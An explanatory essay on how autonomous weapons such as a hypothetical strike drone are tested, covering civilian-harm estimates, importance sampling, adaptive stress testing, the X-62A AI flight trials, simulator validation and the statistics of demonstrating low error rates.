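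After perhaps 100,000 runs, the testers can divide the number of civilians harmed by the number of engagements or by the number of missions. Dividing by missions gives a lower figure if the drone often returns without attacking anything. If a report gives only "casualties per run", readers can't tell which of the two was used.

### What an average conceals

Suppose the runs show that the drone chooses a wrong target in 2% of its engagements, and that it harms 3 civilians on average when it does. When it chooses a right one, it harms 0.1 on average. (These figures are invented too.) Then

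expected harm = 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.06 + 0.098 = 0.158 civilians per engagement

or 158 per 1,000 engagements. Wrong targets account for 60 of the 158, although they make up only 20 of the 1,000 engagements. The other 98 are people near lawful targets, so even perfect identification would prevent less than half of the harm in this example.

This 2% is a share of engagements, whereas the 2% in the farmland example was a false-positive rate. In that example, about 68% of the drone's selections were wrong. If it attacked everything it selected, the expected harm would be about 2.06 civilians per engagement, or 13 times as much as in this case.

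Even when the denominator is clear, an average can hide rare attacks that harm many people. An average of 3 might mean that every wrong attack harms three people, or that 96% harm only a driver while 4% hit a full bus and harm 51 people (0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 51 = 3). The expected harm is 0.158 in both cases. But in the second case, the drone hits a full bus about once in every 1,250 engagements, and a commander might reasonably refuse to use it while accepting one that never harms more than a few people at a time.

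Rare events also make the average unreliable, even when the software is identical from one batch of tests to the next. A batch of 1,000 simulated engagements has about a 45% chance of containing no attack on a bus, in which case the testers would typically estimate about 117 civilians harmed per 1,000 engagements. One such attack would raise the estimate to 168, and two would raise it to 219.

Testers can report the worst cases alongside the average, because a model can cause moderate harm on average and still occasionally choose an extremely harmful strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), an academic simulation in which large language models choose military strikes, uses both measures. One is the average number of simulated casualties over all the strikes a model selects on civilian or dual-use targets. The other takes the most harmful of those strikes in each simulation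 and averages them across simulations.

The experiment didn't test a weapon, but the same measures would work for the drone. The worst case, however, will tend to rise with the number of engagements, because a longer simulation gives the drone more opportunities to cause serious harm. The probability that a single engagement harms more than, say, 20 people doesn't tend to rise in this way.

### Searching for rare failures

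If the most important event happens once in 1,250 engagements, testers will spend most of their computing time on engagements where nothing much goes wrong. *Importance sampling* makes the rare situation common in the simulator and then corrects for the change by giving each run a weight:

weight = real probability of the situation ÷ its probability in the simulator

Suppose a full bus enters the search area on 4 missions in 1,000, and the drone attacks it on a fifth of those missions. With one engagement per mission, this gives the rate of one in 1,250 used above. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the bus would appear about 40 times and the drone would attack it about 8 times.

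If the testers instead put the bus in half of the runs, it appears 5,000 times and the drone attacks it about 1,000 times. Each of these runs has a weight of 0.004 ÷ 0.5 = 0.008, so the 1,000 attacks count as 8. On average the estimate is the same as before, but its typical error falls from about 35% to about 3% without any extra runs.

The correction depends on the figure of 4 in 1,000 being accurate. If buses are three times as common as that, the estimate will be a third of the correct value, however many runs the testers make. The testers also have to think of including buses in the simulation.

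*Adaptive stress testing* is useful when the testers don't know which situations are dangerous. A second program tries to make the weapon fail and learns from its attempts. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the loop, which for the drone would go roughly like this:

1. The search program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a patch of glare or a sudden turn by a lorry driver.
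2. The simulator applies it, lets the drone's software respond and moves the clock forward.
3. The simulator returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether the drone has failed.
4. The search program receives a reward based on that information and adjusts its later choices.

The search program uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error which choices bring the highest total reward. It doesn't need access to the simulator's internal workings or a model of how the weapon works. The reward usually includes the logarithm of the probability of each disturbance. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the sequences that end in failure, the most likely one scores highest.

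At first, most runs won't cause a failure, so the program needs a measure of how close each one came. In the usual scheme, a run that ends without a failure incurs a penalty equal to its "miss distance", as *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains. For two aircraft, this could be how far apart they passed. For the drone, it could be the gap between the score the software gave a lorry and the score needed for an attack. If the threshold is 0.90 and the lorry reached 0.84, the penalty is 0.06, and the program will try more disturbances like the ones that raised the score that far.

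Suppose the search finds two ways to make the drone attack a lorry. The first requires a low sun (a 1 in 20 chance) and a driver who parks beside an irrigation pipe (1 in 50). If these are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 1,000. The second requires a sensor fault with a chance of 1 in 100,000. The program will favour the first because it is more likely, and the engineers should probably fix that one first.

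The method has a good record in civil aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. The search found several categories of near mid-air collisions in a simulator, and its results contributed to the system's certification case. A variant of the method was used to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. A weapons tester could use the same variant to compare two versions of the drone's software and find lorries that only the new version attacks.

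*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars. It found that a search using deep neural networks took less effort than an older technique, Monte Carlo tree search, and found failures that were more likely to occur. The paper left more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians to later work, and a simulation of civilian harm would depend heavily on both.

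Applying the method to a weapon raises further difficulties. Testers have to define failure before the search begins, such as collisions or near misses for a car, as *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) notes. If they define it as an attack on a civilian vehicle, the search will not count an attack on a real launcher that injures twelve people next door. It will also rank a fairly likely attack on a lorry above a rarer attack on a full bus. The work on flight management systems modified the reward to include the severity of a failure as well as its likelihood, which would help the search find the attack on the bus.

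A tester can reasonably assign a probability to a gust of wind, but an enemy who discovers that the drone attacks lorries parked beside pipes can park them that way every day. Ranking failures by their natural likelihood would then badly underestimate the risk. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, argue more broadly that simulation-based testing developed for civilian use still needs validation under adversarial and contested conditions.

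Adaptive stress testing can find failures for engineers to repair, but it doesn't measure how often they happen. Estimating a failure rate requires ordinary runs or importance sampling. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the weapon is safe, because it may have missed the scenarios in which the weapon fails.

### The X-62A air combat trials

One well-publicized case of combat software moving from simulation to real aircraft began with dogfights, the close-range duels between fighter planes. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started with dogfights because human pilots also have to master basic manoeuvres before attempting more complicated missions. In the trials, companies entered programs that flew a simulated F-16. These programs practised against others supplied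 by DARPA, including one that behaved like a cruise missile, and against other finalists and expert human pilots.

The winning program, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 in a virtual reality simulator, according to *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021). The result was partly due to the simulated setting. The developers had not yet trained the program to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, according to The Washington Times (2024), so it could try head-on attacks that no safety officer would have allowed in a real flight.

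In December 2022, developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified F-16 the Air Force uses as a flying testbed. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the move from simulated to real F-16s took less than three years. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

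So much rewriting shows that the team could learn quickly from its flights. It also makes the flights harder to combine as evidence, because the program changed between the first flight and the last.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes the flights as the first such tests between an F-16 flown by AI and one flown by a person. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then flew offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to DefenseScoop (2024). At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won these fights, although the score of the simulated fight is public.

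Edwards Air Force Base presents the X-62A dogfights as proof that aircraft can safely use "non-deterministic" AI, which may not respond in the same way every time. They show that this was possible with a safety pilot on board, but in quite artificial conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from a partnership between the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes that the tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or any missions beyond air-to-air combat. The Air Force planned to continue the work with F-16s in their normal operational configuration, while DARPA planned research on groups of aircraft with incomplete information.

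A separate series of flights in September 2024 tested Guardrails, a safety filter meant to keep the aircraft within set limits. It succeeded at all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). Because a human was flying, the tests did not show how the filter would interact with an AI combat program.

The X-62A test aircraft first used live sensor data to guide an AI interception in spring 2026. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that such aircraft usually fly against targets that exist only as data, because real sensor readings are noisy and incomplete. In the 2026 tests, an infrared sensor tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to an AI program, which steered the X-62A into position to intercept it. According to EIN Presswire's *X-62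 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the Air Force Test Pilot School ran the tests in April, alongside others that put a third party's AI program on the aircraft and tested stricter safety limits.

The live data filled one of the gaps in the earlier flights. The program still didn't have to work out whether the T-38 was an enemy, and the published accounts don't mention jamming or a weapon release. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 successful AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. The company, which built both the aircraft and the AI program, doesn't say how many intercepts the program attempted, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

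## When simulated results can be trusted

The X-62A's developers could check their simulator by flying a real aircraft. The drone's testers can check only perhaps 40 of their 100,000 simulated runs with real flights. They need other evidence to trust the rest, which militaries usually seek in three steps called verification, validation and accreditation.

*Verification* works as it does for a weapon, except that testers check the simulation's code against its own design. Suppose the design specifies that the warhead's misses have a standard deviation of 2.8 metres along each axis. A verifier runs the code and checks that the simulated misses have that spread and that no one entered feet instead of metres.

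For *validation*, testers compare the model with the real world, for example by dropping dummy warheads on a range and measuring where they land. If the real standard deviation is 5 metres and the model uses a different figure, the model has failed validation even though the code passed verification.

*Accreditation* is an official's decision to accept the simulation as evidence for one stated purpose. The official judges whether the simulation's known faults matter for that purpose. A simulator with crude graphics may be good enough to show whether the drone stays inside its ten-kilometre square, but useless for showing whether it attacks grain lorries. Accreditation for one purpose doesn't carry over to the other. In practice, it also lapses when the weapon's software changes and the simulator still contains the old version.

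### The Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 fighter shows how long it can take to establish that simulated results can be trusted. The Pentagon needed 64 trials in the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator at a naval air station in Maryland, to finish the aircraft's operational testing. Pilots there fly a software copy of the F-35, known as the "F-35-in-a-box", against simulated aircraft and air defences.

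The Pentagon had hoped to decide on full-rate production of the F-35 in December 2019, but the date kept slipping because the simulator wasn't ready (Navy Times, 2023). The trials were due to finish in September 2020, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Completes Joint Simulation Environment Testing*, but ended on 21 September 2023 (Military Times, 2023). Some of the delay came from disputes over intellectual property and software licences, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*.

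The F-35 programme's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, in the 2023 annual report of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing. The simulator still had 65 known deficiencies, spread across its models of the F-35, the surroundings, and enemy and friendly forces. DOT&E reviewed the testers' plans for working around them, judged that the trials would be adequate and allowed them to proceed. The testers ran all 64 trials that month: 11 of defence against enemy aircraft, 22 of defence against cruise missiles, and 31 that combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

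The number 65 is hard to interpret without knowing what the deficiencies were. A badly drawn cloud layer might not matter, but an enemy radar that detects the F-35 too late could affect most of the results. DOT&E's conclusions about the aircraft's performance are in a classified report from February 2024, so outsiders can't check how much the limitations mattered.

The evidence also came late. By the end of September 2023, manufacturers had already built 628 F-35s for the American services. Full-rate production was approved in March 2024, after nearly thirteen years of production, according to the following year's edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*.

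By then the software had changed. The simulator had to be accredited again before testers could use it for the next version, and the programme planned to complete that in fiscal year 2026. The problem would be much worse for an autonomous drone whose developers retrain its classifier every month. Its testers would need a way to recheck the affected parts of the simulator quickly, or their evidence would always be about an outdated version of the drone.

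### Matching simulated runs to live ones

To validate the drone's simulator, testers fly the real drone over real vehicles and record everything they can, including the drone's path, the wind, the angle of the sun, the dust, where each lorry stood and what score the software gave it. They then rebuild the same scene in the simulator and run it many times, slightly varying whatever they couldn't measure exactly. If the simulator is good, the live result should look like one of the simulated ones.

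Suppose that on one live pass the software gives a lorry a score of 0.71, while 95% of the simulated repeats of that pass fall between 0.52 and 0.68. That could be chance, since about 2 of every 40 live results should fall outside their 95% range even if the simulator is perfect. If 11 of 40 do, the simulator is almost certainly wrong, and if all 11 are above their range, its scores are too low.

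It is much better to compare scores than attacks. Suppose the simulated scores for lorries average 0.667 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and roughly follow a normal distribution. Then about 1% of lorries exceed the drone's threshold of 0.90. If real lorries score just 0.045 higher on average, about 3% exceed it. **An error that would be hard to see on a graph has tripled the number of lorries the drone attacks.**

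Counting attacks would probably not reveal this. If the simulator were right, the testers would most likely see none of 40 lorries exceed the threshold, but even at the higher rate there is a 30% chance of the same result. The average score over 40 independent passes, however, has a typical random error of 0.1 ÷ √40 ≈ 0.016. The gap of 0.045 is nearly three times as large, so the testers would probably notice it.

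If testers have 40 test flights to compare with a simulator, they will be tempted to adjust it until it matches all of them. Those flights then can't show that the simulator is accurate, because the testers adjusted it to match them. They might instead use 25 flights for the adjustments and hold back 15 to check the result. Better still, they could record the simulator's predictions for those 15 before anyone flies them.

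Even a good match on held-back flights supports only limited conclusions. If the simulator agrees with live flights at noon and at six in the evening, in clear air over dry fields, it is reasonable to trust it at three in the afternoon over the same fields. Trusting it in a dust storm means assuming that the physics it leaves out doesn't matter there, and the clear-air flights don't support that assumption. The simulator may also match live flights only because its errors offset each other. Its images might be too sharp, which lowers the lorries' scores, while its lorries look too much like launchers, which raises them. These errors could cancel out at noon and still add up at dusk.

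Testers with few live flights should check the simulation's components separately as well as its final result. For example, they can often check whether the simulated glare is accurate without waiting for a flight in which the drone attacks a target.

### Which components can be checked

Flight is the easiest part of a simulation to check. The same laws of motion apply everywhere, and testers can fly the drone unarmed hundreds of times and measure in metres how far its path is from the simulated one. But the flights only test the model in the weather they were flown in.

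*Sensors* are harder because the simulated image has to affect the software as a real one would. An image can look convincing to a person and still lack some faint texture that the classifier relies on. Testers can park a lorry on the range, photograph it from many angles, render the same views in the simulator and compare the classifier's scores on the two sets. They can do this for any vehicle they own, but they probably don't own the enemy's newest launcher, so they have to use a mock-up or photographs from whatever angles are available.

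Angles matter a great deal, as the US Air Force found with an experimental target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson described the trial in December 2021, and Patrick Tucker reported it for Defense One. The program had done well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile in images taken at a slant. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. Its accuracy fell to perhaps 25%, while its own stated confidence was 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. (Engineers call such a mismatch between training and use distribution shift.)

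Simpson's figures were rough, and "accuracy" could mean several things here. But if the figures apply to the same 100 judgments, anyone who trusted the program's confidence would have expected 10 errors and got 75. Tests in a simulator that rendered only slanted views would not have revealed the problem, and the program's confidence could not substitute for testing the missing views, because it came from the same training.

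Engineers can test much of a *weapon effects* model without a war. They can explode a warhead among panels that catch the fragments, then count the holes, which gives good data on how far fragments travel over open ground. Walls and the debris they throw are harder to model because buildings differ. Injuries can only be inferred from dummies, accidents and past attacks.

Models of *enemy behaviour* cover both the enemy's equipment and how people use it. Testers can sometimes measure the equipment's capabilities, such as the range of a jammer, on a captured example or estimate them from intelligence. To check how the model represents people's behaviour, testers can ask their own troops to play the enemy and see whether the simulated enemy hides its launchers in similar places. This validates the model only against their own troops. A real enemy may have other habits, and will change them after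 losing a few launchers.

*Civilian behaviour* is the hardest part of a simulation to validate. Before a war, traffic counts and satellite images can show how many lorries use a road on market day. But once the fighting starts, some families leave, others take them in, and drivers avoid the main road because soldiers are on it. No ethical experiment can show how a crowd reacts to a real explosion. Records of past strikes could help, but militaries have often failed to count the civilians they killed, and people in another city may not behave as people in Mosul did.

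An honest report would therefore give several estimates of civilian harm, one for each plausible assumption about how civilians behave. It might give one estimate for everyone staying indoors after the first explosion and another for neighbours running out to help.

### When one input is wrong

The simulation of harm to civilians used an invented wrong-target rate of 2% of engagements. A wrong attack harmed 3 civilians on average and a right one harmed 0.1, which gave 0.158 civilians per engagement. Now suppose that the rate in the field is 6%, because real lorries score a little higher than simulated ones:

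expected harm = 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × 0.1 = 0.18 + 0.094 = 0.274 civilians per engagement

The drone now harms 274 civilians per 1,000 engagements instead of 158, an increase of 73%, although nothing else in the simulation has changed. The advice to the engineers changes too. At 2%, most of the harm came from strikes on correct targets with civilians nearby, so a smaller warhead looked worthwhile. At 6%, strikes on wrong targets cause about two thirds of the harm, so a better classifier looks more urgent.

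More simulated runs would not have exposed the error. With 100,000 simulated engagements, the random error in the 2% estimate would typically be about 0.04 percentage points, so the estimate would look precise but still be 4 percentage points too low.

Testers can change the other inputs in the same way to see which ones matter. This table triples each in turn:

| What the simulation got wrong | Civilians harmed per engagement |
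|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.158 |
| Wrong-target rate is 6%, not 2% | 0.274 |
| A wrong attack harms 9 people, not 3 | 0.278 |
| A right attack harms 0.3 people, not 0.1 | 0.354 |
| All three | 0.822 |

The figure of 0.1 civilians hurt in attacks on real targets has the largest effect of any single input, though it looks minor, because it applies to almost every engagement. It depends on the warhead, which engineers can measure, and on how many people are nearby, which they mostly can't. If all three inputs are wrong, the harm is more than five times the original estimate.

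This kind of analysis can also show which live tests are worth running. With the other inputs fixed, expected harm is 0.1 + 2.9w civilians per engagement, where w is the wrong-target rate. Suppose a commander will accept no more than 0.2, a limit invented for this example. The drone meets it if w is below about 3.4%. The testers therefore need good evidence of whether the true rate is above or below 3.4%, but they don't need to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 2%.

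### Ten days in the Mojave

In July 2026 the US Army took new drones and communications equipment to Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert for Project Convergence Capstone 6, ten days of mock combat involving about 9,700 soldiers. The temperature approached 110°F (43°C). Servers overheated, and batteries ran flat and wouldn't recharge, according to a Wall Street Journal report retold by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026).

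Sergeant Ramontez Bennett was flying a drone made by Anduril, an American defence start-up. It was supposed to circle overhead, but the heat forced it to land. He said a gust of wind could throw it against a hillside, and it lost its signal behind ridges. Anduril acknowledged the overheating and said it had previously tested the drone in heat and cold.

That earlier testing is the most useful detail for judging simulations. "Tested in heat" can mean an hour in a hot chamber, but the desert adds direct sun, hot rock and dust, and the drone has to hover while its operator looks for a target. According to DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), Bennett had to keep the drone, a Bolt-M, moving because it would overheat if it stayed up too long. Another team had to wipe "moon dust" off a drone's lens before flying it. A simulator might include heat, dust and hovering but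 still miss their combined effect if its designers treated them separately.

Heat could also make an autonomous drone more dangerous without grounding it. Many processors slow down when they get hot, so the drone would travel further between images during its dive. A simulation based on a cool processor's speed would overestimate the drone's chance of detecting a child in the road.

However, the exercise did not test that sort of drone. The Journal reports that soldiers flew the drones without full autonomy or any help from AI. DefenseScoop reports that some models could track a target automatically, but soldiers identified the targets and decided what to strike. No simulated predictions for these drones appear to be public, so the failures don't measure the error of any particular simulator.

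Some of the apparent failures had other causes. Bennett had flown the Bolt-M less than half its advertised range of more than 12 miles, but soldiers had to share the airspace and often chose short flights so they could make more of them. Another manufacturer, Theiss, whose drone took ten minutes to get off the ground, said the drone was more than three years old and its batteries might have degraded. The Army also kept the manufacturers out of the training area, which made it hard for them to tell a fault from an operator's mistake. Its test command concentrated on the new command network, where evaluators matched soldiers' complaints with digital logs. Detailed logs from each drone would let engineers recreate its flights in a simulator and see what the model lacked.

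Live exercises can also lead to remedies. Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026) reports that when heat slowed some Starlink satellite terminals, soldiers soaked T-shirts in ice water and draped them over the antennas. This worked well enough that generals questioned the need for tougher and much more expensive equipment. A simulation of the network might have predicted the overheating, but someone would still have had to think of the remedy.

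### What cannot be staged live

Live tests have gaps that only simulation can fill. The F-35's simulated trials included modern enemy systems that the Pentagon doesn't have on its open-air ranges, where emitters imitate the signals of enemy radars. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* says the simulator made an adequate test of the F-35 possible, because testers could not have staged such dense threats in the open air. It also says that AI is too complex for dedicated operational tests alone, but that testers should validate their simulations with live data.

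The argument for simulation is even stronger for a drone that may fly over a crowded market. Testers could hire actors and use a dummy warhead, but they could afford only a small crowd, and the actors would know they were safe. A simulator can put 2,000 people in the market, then repeat the test with the sun ten degrees lower or the launcher one street further away. Even if the simulated crowd is unrealistic, the army can use it to compare two versions of the drone's software, as long as the crowd's flaws don't bias the comparison.

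Live tests are also partly artificial. The Mojave exercise ended with soldiers firing blanks in an attack on a mock town. Staff also connected the live troops to crewed simulators and computer-generated forces, according to the U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*. Even if a simulator matches such an exercise perfectly, both may differ from a war.

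How much validation a simulation needs also depends on what its users want to conclude. If a simulated drone attacks a bus at dusk, engineers can photograph a real bus in the same light and run the pictures through the software. They'll soon know whether the problem is real, even if the simulator is poor. But if no simulated drone attacks a bus in 100,000 runs, the engineers have no specific failure to check, and the army has to rely on the simulator's accuracy.

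## How many tests it takes to establish an error rate

If the drone makes 100 attacks in realistic trials and every one hits a real launcher, its observed rate of wrong targets is 0%, but it could still attack a grain lorry in the future. A drone that chooses a wrong target in 1% of its attacks has about a 37% chance of making 100 attacks without a mistake. Testers need to know how high the true rate could be when the trials show no mistakes.

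Below, a trial is one attack and a failure is an attack on a wrong target, unless otherwise stated.

### A run without failures

Call the true wrong-target rate p. The chance that one attack goes right is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent attacks all go right is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers make n large enough to bring this chance down to 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

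If a drone completes 299 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. For small rates, the number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the rate.

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million |

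The 95% means that a drone with an error rate of 1% or worse would pass the test at most one time in 20. A drone that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to be good, because if a manufacturer submitted only bad drones, every drone that passed would be bad.

The rule can also reject weapons that are well within the limit. A drone with a true error rate of 0.2%, one fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A manufacturer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either a much better drone or a test plan that allows some failures.

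### When a trial fails

If the plan allows one failure, testers add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that a drone's error rate is below 1% takes 473 trials if one failure is allowed, and 628 if two are. Testers have to choose the number of trials before they start. If they plan for 299 trials with no failures and extend to 473 only when one fails, a drone with a 1% error rate has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

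Testers often want a range for the true failure rate as well as a pass-or-fail result. The usual "exact" method for calculating one is the Clopper–Pearson interval. The upper end of a 95% interval is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing as few failures as the test produced, or fewer. The lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or more.

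With 2 failures in 40 trials, the observed error rate is 5% and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 16.9%. With 20 failures in 400 trials, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 3.1% to 7.6%.

### What the arithmetic assumes

These numbers are correct only if the trials are independent, resemble real use and all test the same system.

Trials are not *independent* if one failure makes another more likely. If a drone dives at the same launcher 299 times in one afternoon, the results mostly show how it handles that launcher in that light. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists other causes of dependence, such as a first failure that corrupts the software's internal state, or conditions that get steadily harder.

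In one model, each failure has a fixed probability of being followed immediately by another. If the overall failure rate is 1% and that probability is 50%, it takes 591 trials without a failure to give the same confidence as 299 independent ones. If the probability is 90%, it takes 2,956. Because the failures come in bursts, the stretches between them are longer, so a failure-free run of a given length is weaker evidence of a low rate.

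Salako and Zhao also found that a long clean record can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. They consider an assessor who starts out 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, but who has some doubts whether test results are independent. Clean tests at first raise the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. After enough clean tests, that confidence starts to fall, because the tests may be too easy or the scorers may be missing failures. In some cases, a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than none, since they show that the tests can produce failures and that the scorers can detect them. This result applies to the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs, so it may not hold for a less cautious assessor.

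Trials *resemble real use* if each condition comes up as often in the tests as it will in the field. Suppose a drone picks a wrong target in 0.2% of attacks by day and 5% at dusk. If 30% of its real attacks will be at dusk, its error rate in the field will be 1.64%. If only 5% of the trials are at dusk, its error rate in testing will be 0.44%, and it will have a 27% chance of getting through 299 trials without an error. If 30% of the trials were at dusk, that chance would be 0.7%.

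The last assumption, an *unchanged system*, usually stops holding after a failed trial, because engineers want to fix the fault. They could then restart the test from zero, but with enough attempts an unimproved drone could still pass by chance. If the fixes don't help, a drone with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing each attempt and a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

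Littlewood and Wright proposed a more cautious rule in 1997, which is to keep counting the earlier failures and assume that the fix achieved nothing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give an example in which the aim is to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. If the software never fails in testing, 4,602 tests are enough. After one failure the total rises to 9,229, and after two to 13,855.

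### Rates too low to test

In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Some flight software had to have a failure probability of around 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. They calculated that software with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours. A test of one copy would run for more than a million years on average before the first failure, and a test of 10,000 copies at once would run for 114 years.

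Engineers had hoped to reduce the testing needed by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of a program and found far more coinciding failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argued that proving independence at very low failure rates would take as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system. The same doubt applies to a drone with two classifiers, which may well mistake the same lorry for a launcher if both were trained on the same photographs.

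Littlewood and Strigini made a similar case in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found the basic message still valid but complained that others had read a fixed limit into it, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They thought the limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much confidence people want.

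The argument doesn't rule out testing a weapon to an error rate of 1% per attack, since 299 trials are expensive but possible. It is stronger when the error rate is measured per vehicle the drone flies over. To show that the drone wrongly selects fewer than one civilian vehicle in a million, testers would have to test it on about 3 million vehicles without a mistake.

Butler and Finelli conceded an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If software receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the aviation standard falls to 16 days. A drone's decisions to attack are also rare, but testing them is harder to speed up because somebody has to produce a realistic scene for each test and decide whether the answer was right, and both usually take longer than running the software.

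### Ways to need fewer tests

Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory takes a middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014). He argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is probably not practical in every case. There are four common ways to estimate reliability from fewer live trials.

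In Bayesian methods, testers begin with a probability for each possible failure rate, based on what they already know, and update those probabilities after each trial. In the simplest version, prior evidence counts as extra trials. If the team decides that its experience with an earlier drone is worth 200 clean trials, it needs only 99 more to reach a required total of 299. The figure of 200 is open to doubt, because the earlier drone may have had a different camera or flown over different terrain.

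Even a prior that looks neutral can greatly reduce the number of tests required. The figure of 4,602 tests assumes that, before testing, all failure rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely. Salako and Muhammad repeated the calculation for an assessor who keeps only the probabilities that the original prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst about everything else. That assessor needs 46,861 tests without a failure. Assumptions about the rates within each range had therefore reduced the required testing by about nine tenths.

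**Simulated trials.** Testers can count each simulated attack as a fraction of a live one. Suppose an improved drone makes 40 live attacks and 100,000 simulated ones without a failure. If a simulated attack counts for a thousandth of a live one, the total is equivalent to 140 trials, and the testers can claim a rate below 2.1%. If it counts for a hundredth, the total is 1,040 and the claim becomes 0.29%. **The discount matters more than anything the drone did.**

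No discount for simulated runs is quite right, because extra runs don't correct an error in the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly in 2011 that cheap computing had made enormous numbers of simulated tests possible, so the limit was now how far people trusted the test equipment and the scoring. Separate evidence that the simulation is valid can justify a better discount.

In a sequential design, testers look at the results after every trial and stop as soon as they are clear enough. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the standard method during the Second World War. Suppose testers want to accept a drone with a 1% error rate and reject one with a 5% error rate, with about a 5% risk of a wrong decision either way. They accept the drone after 72 trials without a failure. Each failure adds about 39 trials to that total, and they reject the drone if it fails twice in the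 first eight trials.

This saves a lot of ammunition when testing bad weapons. It doesn't help with a drone that has a perfect record, because testers can already rule out a 5% error rate in 59 trials under the zero-failure rule. Testers also have to set the stopping rule in advance, or they may stop when they like the result.

**Reliability growth curves.** If engineers fix each fault as they find it, the failure rate should fall, and a curve through the falling rates gives a prediction for the latest version. The Department of Defense includes performance growth curves among its methods for autonomous systems. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which the failure probability of a program fell as its bugs were removed:

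| Bugs removed | Measured failure probability per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.00077 |

On the fitted curve, each fix cuts the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value, so the curve predicts about 0.00006 for the next version. But the last fix measured had cut it only to about two thirds, and the curve's prediction for that version was already too low by a factor of three. Reaching the aviation standard along this curve would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

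A manager can still use a growth curve to judge whether a development programme is improving. The curve is weak evidence about the version that will be fielded, particularly for a classifier, because retraining can make a classifier worse.

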